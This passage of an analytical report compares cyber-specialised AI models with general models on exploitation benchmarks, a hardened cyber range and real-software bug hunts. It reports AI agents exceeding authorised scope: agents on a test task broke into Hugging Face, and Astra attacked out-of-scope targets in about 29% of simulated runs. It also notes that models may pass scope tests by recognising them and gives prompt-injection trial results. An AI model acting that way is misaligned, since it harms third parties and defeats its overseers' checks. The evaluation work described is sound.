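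The better control is a second version of the general model that the laboratory has trained only to refuse less. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber preview in May came close to this. Comparing it with the June version, on the same tasks and with the same budget, would have shown what the skill training added. If CyberMaterial is right about the June figures after all, OpenAI published this comparison, and the gain from skill training on ExploitGym was large.

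### Irregular's outside test

Irregular, the company behind FrontierCyber, tested GPT-6 Cyber and Astra before the release and found a smaller difference than OpenAI had. On 288 FrontierCyber challenges, GPT-6 Cyber solved 90 and Astra, the general model, solved 96. Astra's lead of about 2 percentage points is roughly half the standard error, so the result is best treated as a draw. According to Riley, Irregular judged the two models broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps.

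As with ExploitGym, these scores are comparable only within the same version of the benchmark. On the larger set of challenges, Astra solved 33% and GPT-6 Cyber solved 31%, so the two models did about equally well. Astra's September score of 38% (86 of 226) came from the earlier, smaller set, and comparing it with GPT-6 Cyber's 31% would wrongly suggest that security training had done harm.

The disagreement with OpenAI most likely comes from the type of task. ExploitGym measures exploit development, one of the skills OpenAI trains its variants for, whereas on FrontierCyber a model may have to find the flaw first. IBM's CyberPal likewise gained most on tests close to its training material. Irregular's result deserves more weight because the company made neither model, although it worked with OpenAI on the tests.

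GPT-6 Cyber's lead on long tasks is harder to explain, because narrow training can weaken planning and Astra was already strong on such tasks. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of attacks with many stages, Astra averaged 59% against 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and succeeded at least once on 9 of 10 scenarios. GPT-6 Cyber may plan better, or it may spend more tokens, as GPT-5.6-Cyber did. If Irregular ran Astra with its trained refusals in place, refusals compounding over many steps could also explain the lead.

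Some areas showed little progress. On Irregular's tests of evasion (avoiding detection), Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. According to Riley, neither GPT-6 Cyber nor Astra got past fully hardened targets in OpenAI's challenges.

### Flaws in real software

OpenAI's most impressive evidence for GPT-6 Cyber comes from real programs. The model found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's developer, rated high severity. ETV Bharat reports that it also showed that 30 known Firefox problems were more serious than previously thought. In the Linux kernel, it reproduced 1,724 flaws and built working exploits for 948 of them. The bug hunt cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per exploit, according to a TechCrunch figure cited by The Vanguard USA.

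OpenAI also ran GPT-5.6 Sol in the same kernel testing system and got 166 exploits, so the new specialist outscored the previous general model by nearly six to one. Much of that gap could come from Astra's improvement over Sol. A score for Astra in the same system would separate the effect of specialization from that improvement.

The Firefox result is somewhat better evidence. Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer, said that the browser had already been checked with several generations of frontier models when GPT-6 Cyber found the new flaws. But any strong model would probably find more flaws in another search with more computing power, and Grinstead did not describe a matching search with Astra. OpenAI's researchers also used GPT-6 Cyber together with other models on some projects, including work on a serious flaw in the compression program Brotli, so it is difficult to credit the variant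 alone. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* notes that independent verification is limited so far.

### Staying within the authorised targets

A model that refuses less needs to be more reliable about what it attacks. In July, OpenAI agents working on an assigned ExploitGym task broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded with a test called ExploitGym Honeypot, which gives the model a very difficult exploitation task surrounded by supporting services that are deliberately easy to compromise. Any attack on those services counts as a violation.

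| Model | Runs that went out of bounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, in September's tests | 56% |
| GPT-6 Astra, in September's tests | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 5.51% |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 0.07% |

The last two figures are for runs without deployment safety instructions. With the instructions, GPT-6 Cyber had no violations. OpenAI announced the general models' figures in September and the variants' in November. The conditions may have differed, so the table doesn't prove that GPT-5.6-Cyber behaved ten times better than Sol.

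The violation rate clearly fell between the two variants, from 5.51% to 0.07%, but the results do not prove that Astra is safer than GPT-6 Cyber. A rate of 0.07% is about one run in 1,400. If OpenAI tested Astra in that many runs and saw no violations, Astra's true rate could still be as high as 0.2%. OpenAI warns in Astra's system card, the safety document that accompanies the model, that an absence of observed failures does not prove reliability.

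It is unclear how far that improvement carries over to new situations. The Vanguard USA reports that GPT-6 Cyber's training included a simulation modelled on the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI based the honeypot test on the same incident. A model can do well on such a test by recognising the situation.

Independent tests of Astra give reason for doubt. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes scope violations that outside testers found. In AISI's simulations, with OpenAI's cyber screening switched off, a pre-release Astra completed an unrequested attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's honeypot had ranked the two models in the opposite order.

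AISI also reported out-of-scope behaviour in an earlier test that began on 25 July. Two of the 19 events it identified involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved models from another laboratory. Without the number of runs, these counts cannot be used to compare rates.

### Zero Energy

In December, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a far more difficult cyber range than "The Last Ones", and general models solved it. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol had completed "The Last Ones" in 7 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, which left little room to measure stronger models. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and did not plant a path for the attacker to find.

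Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes a network defended with protection for internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and separate domains for office work, administration and research. The agent starts on a machine with a network connection but no account in any domain. It is told to gain administrative control of the research domain and gets no further guidance.

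| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

Even with eleven or twelve successes and no failures, the true success rate could be somewhat below 80%, but the difference from Sol is much too large to be due to chance. AISI reported that the Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen models do on its earlier ranges. The median time fell by almost two thirds between the two Astra versions.

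A misconfigured router in the range made the task easier than AISI intended, because it let the models reach protected internal services from their starting machine without first breaking into the outer systems. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and one of the main Windows protections for stored passwords. The range had automated protection on its computers but no security team to respond, and its software lacked updates released in September 2026 or later. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the design, cautioned that the result does not show that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

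The published results cover only the three general models, not GPT-6 Cyber, which had been out for about a month. Running it on Zero Energy would have tested its reported strength on long tasks in a setting that neither Irregular nor OpenAI controlled. Both Astra models solved every completed run, so GPT-6 Cyber could have shown an advantage only in time or cost. To match the newer general model, it would have had to finish in about 15 hours for about $170. GPT-6 Astra, its base model, took nearly three times that long.

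### Google and Anthropic

Google and Anthropic have also given vetted defenders special access, but the announcements Riley mentions are about who may use a general model. Google offered Gemini 4 Argon to defenders first when it launched the model in September. In October Anthropic reorganised its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers. International Business Times describes Anthropic's offer as access to capabilities that its public models might block, which is closer to Daybreak Blue than to GPT-6 Cyber.

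Vals AI, which benchmarks models, ranks two vetted-access entries alongside general models. Daybreak Blue is 13th with 72.98%, and an entry named Claude Sonnet 5 (Cyber Range) is 23rd with 70.30%, just behind Claude Fable 5.1 with 70.42%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored higher than all three, at 73.69%, with a listed cost of $0.11 against $3.97 for Daybreak Blue. Measuring the effect of vetted access would require scores for the same models under ordinary access, with refusals counted. Without those paired scores, the evidence on whether security training improves a frontier model's skill comes from one company's models.

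## How often a new general model overtook the specialists

OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber on 10 August 2026. The company's next general model, GPT-6 Astra, beat it on ExploitGym 24 days later. This case alone doesn't show that security training usually gives only a few weeks' advantage, because some specialists were already behind the general models of their day when they came out, and few have a later score to compare.

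### A rule for counting

A specialist counts as overtaken when a general model that came out later scores higher on the same test under comparable settings. The time to overtaking runs from the specialist's release to the general model's. If a general model already scored higher when the specialist came out, the specialist was never ahead. All other cases are labeled "cannot be told", though scores for newer models may exist for some of these tests.

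Tests with the same name often come in several versions, and a score on one version is a poor guide to a score on another. Zhuo's team used 40 Cybench tasks, *Beyond Success Rate* used 39 in a version labelled "hard", and Alias Robotics used 35 in one paper and 33 in another. *CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, October 2026) split 40 tasks into 171 smaller questions.

Settings matter as much. OpenAI has published two sets of scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, one at the model's launch, which Penligent reports, and one when it announced Astra in September.

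| Test | Sol at its launch | Sol in September |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 73.5% | 78.5% |
| SEC-bench Pro | 71.2% | 79.1% |
| ExploitGym | 33.7% | 30.3% |

The same model's score varied by 3.4 to 7.9 points. On the version of ExploitBench made from recent flaws, Sol scored 5.5% with the usual limit of 300 turns and 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. A gap of less than about eight points between scores from two separately published tables is therefore weak evidence, even when both tables come from one company.

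Companies also define success differently. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* reported 96% on CyberGym for a security model running inside a larger system. In August 2026 Microsoft clarified that this score counted any input that crashed the program, whether or not it triggered the flaw described in the task. Causing any crash is easier than reproducing a specific flaw.

### The count

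This section adds two models from October 2026 to the comparison, alias3-max, which is Alias Robotics' largest security model, and Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google announced on 28 October. In the table, "general model" means the strongest relevant general model with a score on the test, and F1 combines precision and recall.

| Specialist and release | Test | Specialist's score | General model's score | Result |
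|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIPHER, 2024 | Its makers' test of advice | Best of the models tested | No later score | Cannot be told |
| Hackphyr, September 2024 | Simulated network, largest size | 50% | GPT-4, 82% | Never ahead |
| Sec-Gemini v1, April 2025 | CTI-MCQ | At least 11% ahead | No later score | Cannot be told |
| alias0, alias1, alias2 and alias2-mini, May 2025 to March 2026 | 33 Cybench tasks | 6, 14, 25 and 16 | Best at each release: 7, 16, 27 and 27 | Never ahead |
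| CTF-Dojo 32B, August 2025 | 323 puzzles | 31.9% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 37.2% | Never ahead |
| Cyber-Zero 32B, August 2025 | 323 puzzles | 33.4% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 37.2% | Never ahead |
| gpt-oss-120b with OpenAI's security training, August 2025 | Professional CTF tasks | 3 points below o3 | o3 | Never ahead |
| CyberPal 2.0 20B, October 2025 | CTI-RCM | 87.4% | No later score | Cannot be told |
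| VulnLLM-R, December 2025 | Its makers' code samples | F1 of 0.72 to 0.87 | Codex 5.3, 0.833 on 150 of the samples | Cannot be told |
| Foundation-Sec reasoning version, 2026 | CTI-RCM | 75.3% | No later score | Cannot be told |
| Defense-LLM, 2026 | 150 code samples | F1 of 0.873 | No later score | Cannot be told |
| Cisco's fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, June 2026 | Exploit drafts, out of 26 points | 9.38 | o3, 16.96 | Never ahead |
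| GPT-5.5-Cyber, June 2026 | CyberGym | 85.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 84.5% | Not overtaken by Sol |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | OpenAI's test of finding and writing up flaws | Below Sol's | GPT-5.6 Sol | Overtaken within 1.6 months |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | ExploitGym, August version | Below 32.1% | GPT-6 Astra, 42.4% | Overtaken after 2.4 months |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | SEC-bench Pro | 69.8% | GPT-6 Astra, 85.4%, other settings | Cannot be told |
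| GPT-5.6-Cyber, August 2026 | ExploitGym, August version | 32.1% | GPT-6 Astra, 42.4% | Overtaken after 0.8 months |
| alias3-max, October 2026 | 171 Cybench subtasks | 56.1% | No later score | Cannot be told |
| GPT-6 Cyber, November 2026 | ExploitGym | 48.5% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54.8%, other settings | Cannot be told |

Of these 19 models, nine were never ahead of the general models, two were overtaken on at least one test, and eight cannot be judged. The count leaves out Primus, MiST and RedSage, whose makers compared them with base models or models of similar size, and Attack-LLM, which has no score of its own.

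Eight of the specialized models cannot be judged because they have no matching later score. Seven of them beat at least one strong closed model when they came out, while CIPHER beat only open-weight models. The specialists with the best claims to a lead are therefore mostly ones that cannot be judged, so the count is weak evidence of how long a real lead lasts. Only the leads of OpenAI's cyber variants can be timed.

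Results from separate tests can partly stand in for a few of the missing comparisons. Cisco's researchers measured GPT-5 at 72.8% on CTI-RCM, and IBM reported 87.4% for CyberPal, which suggests that CyberPal led GPT-5 on this kind of question. But scores from separate tests may not be comparable. The CTI-RCM score for another small model, DeepHat, fell by 23 points between two Cisco reports. GPT-5 also came out before CyberPal, so even a matched comparison would not show a new general model overtaking a specialist.

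Dahiya's team ran six newer general models on 150 of VulnLLM-R's original test samples. The best of them scored an F1 of 0.833, which lies between VulnLLM-R's main results for C (0.737) and Java (0.870). Whether it overtook VulnLLM-R depends on the mix of languages among the 150 samples and on how each team calculated F1. Running VulnLLM-R on the same samples would have settled the question, but the team did not do so, although the model is small and anyone can download it.

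### CTF-Dojo: behind from the start

When Zhuo's team published CTF-Dojo's 32B model in August 2025, it solved 103 puzzles, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 120 under the same conditions. Because CTF-Dojo's model was already behind a frontier model, no later model could overtake it.

The later results, taken alone, make the overtaking look more dramatic. *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks*, from April 2026, covers ten general models from seven developers on all 200 puzzles of NYU CTF Bench. It reports that Claude 4.5 Opus solved 59% and Gemini 3 Pro 52%. On 192 puzzles from the same collection, CTF-Dojo had solved 20 (about 10%) and Cyber-Zero 26 (about 14%). Claude 4.5 Opus came out three months after both, so the figures seem to show that a general model overtook the specialists in three months.

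The test conditions also differed greatly. In the April study, a planning agent divided the work among other agents, which used Kali Linux, an operating system for security testers, with more than 100 tools installed. Zhuo's team gave each model one simple scaffold and 40 turns. The April study also changed each part of its system separately to measure its effect. Kali Linux alone raised scores by 9.5 percentage points over Ubuntu, an ordinary version of Linux. Automatically written instructions and tips for each category of puzzle often lowered scores when the tools were already good, and giving the planner and the other agents different models brought no meaningful benefit.

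The 45-point gap between Claude 4.5 Opus and Cyber-Zero is nearly five times the effect of the operating system, so most of it probably comes from the models. However, the April study measured that effect only for its own system, and Cyber-Zero might have gained more or less from the extra tools. The comparison shows how far general models had moved ahead of the 2025 specialists, but not when they overtook them.

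*CyberEvolver* (2026) includes a timeline of the best reported scores on NYU CTF Bench, beginning with GPT-4, which solved 10 of 200 puzzles. Scores clearly rise over time, but the timeline cannot show when a general model overtook the specialists, because the papers calculated their results in different ways. The score from *CTFusion* (2026), another study of hacking agents, counts a puzzle as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, while the Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo scores count one attempt. The newest experiments also use only 192 of the puzzles, because eight no longer start.

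### GPT-5.5-Cyber: a different answer on each test

GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym in June 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model that followed it that summer, scored 84.5%. The specialist stayed ahead by 1.1 points, but that is about 17 of 1,507 tasks, less than one standard error, so the lead could easily be chance. Astra might have passed both, but OpenAI did not include CyberGym in its results for Astra.

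depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, from a security company, gives a reason to drop the test. When CyberGym appeared in June 2025, the best single model, Claude Sonnet 4, solved 17.9% of its tasks. Claude Mythos Preview reached 83.1% in April 2026, so general models did most of the climbing before GPT-5.5-Cyber existed. depthfirst found that some of the remaining failures came from faults in the test, such as descriptions that did not match the flaw or inputs that triggered a different bug. It suspects that a difference between 90% and 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than skill. By the same logic, a specialist could stay at the top of the ranking because developers had stopped reporting the test.

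GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% on ExploitGym and GPT-5.6-Cyber scored 32.1%, but this does not show a decline because OpenAI changed its version of the test between June and August. Sol's score also fell, from 33.7% at launch to 30.3% in September, which is consistent with the new version being harder.

The 32.1% evidently belongs with the November scores, because GPT-6 Cyber's 48.5% is 51% higher, the improvement OpenAI advertised. OpenAI also reported in August that GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.5-Cyber on the new version. GPT-5.5-Cyber must therefore have scored below 32.1% on that version, at least 7.4 points under its June result.

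The models can therefore be ranked without the June score. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored below GPT-5.6-Cyber, which scored 32.1%. Astra overtook both with 42.4%. This ranking depends on OpenAI having used the same version of the test from August to November. OpenAI ran Astra without the usual six-hour limit, but says the limit makes little difference because the model works fast.

Refusals do not weaken this conclusion. OpenAI switched off Astra's production safeguards for the test, and any tasks the model still declined could only have lowered its score. The new figures also make GPT-5.6-Cyber's early lead over Sol, its base model, look small. That lead was 1.8 points, or about 16 of 898 tasks, which is less than one standard error.

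OpenAI's test of finding and writing up flaws gives the cleanest result, because OpenAI compared all the models in one experiment. By 10 August, seven weeks after the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber came out, the general model Sol had beaten it on this test. OpenAI had not yet released the next variant.

SEC-bench Pro, which tests long searches for flaws, is the hardest case to classify. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 69.8%, Sol 71.2% at launch and Astra 85.4% in September. VPN Central's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5-Cyber to Help Defenders Find and Patch Vulnerabilities Faster* describes the June results as tests of a single model, and OpenAI separately listed a score for several agents working together. Sol's 71.2% is therefore probably a fair comparison with GPT-5.5-Cyber's score, but it is only 1.4 points higher.

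Astra's lead over GPT-5.5-Cyber is much larger, but Astra was tested under the September settings, under which Sol scored 7.9 points higher. With the same gain, GPT-5.5-Cyber would have scored 77.7%, still well below Astra. Astra probably overtook it, but the settings differ too much to count the result.

### GPT-6 Cyber and Gemini 4 Carbon

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon may already have been ahead. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026) gives Carbon 54.8% on ExploitGym, against 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber, and 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, both without guardrails.

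The 6.3-point gap on ExploitGym is about 57 tasks, too many to attribute to chance if both companies ran the full set. But OpenAI's new version of the test lowered GPT-5.5-Cyber's score by more than that, at least 7.4 points. Nobody can tell which model is better without knowing whose version Google used and with what time limit. Cyber Security 360's *Gemini 4 Carbon, Google porta gli agenti AI nella caccia alle falle* (2026) lists Gemini 4 Argon, Google's general model from September, at 42.0%, almost the same as Astra's 42.4%, which is a hint that the versions may be similar.

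It is also unclear whether Carbon is a general model. Google designed it for software engineering and cybersecurity and offered it first to a small group of defenders, but plans to sell it to developers, businesses and consumers, as it would a general model. Carbon gained 12.8 points over Argon on ExploitGym, but 3.0 on a test of repairing flaws. Carbon is evidence for specialization if the larger gain came from security training, and against it if the gain came from training on software in general. Google has not published a comparison that separates the effects of the two kinds of training.

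### What the count misses

Developers rebuild specialists on newer models, so an overtaken specialist may not stay behind for long. Between 22 June and 5 November 2026, a cyber variant had OpenAI's best ExploitGym score for the first 73 days, and the general model Astra had it for the remaining 63. GPT-6 Cyber, which was built from Astra, then took the lead back. A customer who always used the newest cyber variant would have seen its lead come and go.

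Published results also over-represent successful specialists, because a company that trains a specialist and finds it no better than the base model has little reason to announce it. OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss-120b is an exception, because a low score supported the company's decision to release the model. The true share of specialists that never led is therefore probably higher than nine in 19.

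Leaked test material, by contrast, favors later general models. NYU CTF Bench draws on student competitions held between 2017 and 2023. Players have posted solutions online, and each year new models have more of them to learn from. The risk extends to newer tests, since OpenAI's model page lists a February 2026 knowledge cutoff for GPT-5.6 Cyber, eight months after CyberGym appeared. A general model that beats an older specialist on such a test may have trained on the answers, which the specialist was less likely to have seen because it was trained earlier.

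A model can get a correct flag by working out the puzzle, remembering it, or finding a shortcut, so one way to check a result is to look at how the model reached its answer. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) tested six of the strongest general models on 240 challenges from four older collections, including Cybench, at up to $3 per attempt. Two models from different developers then read the record of each attempt. The same check would make a comparison with an old specialist more trustworthy.

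### Where a specialist can keep an advantage

A specialist that is less capable than a general model can still be the better choice, because small specialists can run cheaply on a customer's own computer. Alias Robotics' smallest model, alias3-micro, has about 4 billion parameters and needs roughly 10 gigabytes of memory. In the company's test of 171 Cybench subtasks, with one attempt and five steps each, it solved 36 (21.1%), while its base model, Qwen3.5-4B, solved 13 (7.6%). Gemma-4 E4B, a small general model from Google, scored 12.7%, and a general model with 27 billion parameters, compressed to a similar memory size, scored 8.2%.

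The gain is largest when a model has to make many simple decisions. The small model has a fast mode that picks one of several given answers without writing any text. Mayoral-Vilches reports that this mode screened about 80 files a second for traces of an attack, compared with about seven for the same method on the company's 30-billion-parameter model. The fast mode also recognised the model's own refusals with 96.5% accuracy in 47 milliseconds, while the 800-billion-parameter alias3-max took 4.6 seconds on the same test and reached 94.5%. A larger general model would have to use far less computing power to replace a small specialist in this sort of work.

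Specialists are not always cheaper. GPT-5.6 Cyber costs $12.50 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, while Astra, which beat it on ExploitGym, costs $10 and $50. Google's introductory price for Carbon is $2 and $10. Cheap general models have also become good at puzzles. In the April study of NYU CTF Bench, Gemini 3 Flash cost about five cents per solved puzzle.

Privacy is the most durable argument for specialized models, because a more capable closed model does not remove the concern. Prompts to a hosted model can contain passwords, network settings and unfixed flaws, and Mayoral-Vilches notes that many contracts forbid sending these to an outside company. His measurements suggest that the loss of skill from giving up a hosted model is bearable for some tasks. Alias Robotics' 30-billion-parameter model, alias3-mini, needs about 36 gigabytes and solved 40.9% of the subtasks,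 while Claude Opus 5.5 solved 29.2%.

The five-step limit or refusals may have contributed to Opus 5.5's low score, since an earlier Opus model solved 27 of 33 whole Cybench tasks when it had up to 300 turns. Turning on extended reasoning changed Opus 5.5's result by at most one subtask. Mistral Large 4, another large general model, solved 54.4%, almost the same as alias3-max (56.1%). Privacy is a reason to run a model locally, but general open-weight models can also run locally, so privacy favours a specialist only where security training makes the local model better.

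Of the specialists' advantages, fewer refusals had the largest measured effect. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95.0% of OpenAI's advanced security requests, while Sol answered 2.0%, even with vetted access. Mayoral-Vilches writes that frontier models have stopped partway through authorised investigations, citing their usage policies. Greater skill in Astra would not help a tester whose requests it declines, and OpenAI said at the launch that the model would refuse to write programs demonstrating a flaw. But this advantage depends more on the laboratories' decisions than on what a specialist has learned, and a version of the general model that refuses less could remove it.

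A specialized model can also have weaknesses that its base model lacks. In 165 trials of whether hidden instructions in a document or message could misdirect a model, alias3-micro made 29 unwanted tool requests, while its base model made none. That fault is risky in an agent with access to a client's network.

Low false alarm rates are the specialists' least certain advantage. Defense-LLM's false positive rate of 9.7% was the lowest in its test, but chance could explain its lead over the best general model. The fast mode of alias3-micro wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless requests as attempts to trick a model, compared with 14.3% for its slower written mode. But the fast mode also caught fewer real attempts, 88.9% against 96.6%, so much of the difference may come from a higher threshold for flagging.

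Security training made alias3-micro worse at one part of sorting alerts, which is picking out the penetration-test findings that should be discarded. Its written mode caught 22.6% of them, compared with 87.1% for its base model. General models are also improving in this area. According to Help Net Security, Google found that Carbon made about half as many unsupported claims as Argon in internal tests.
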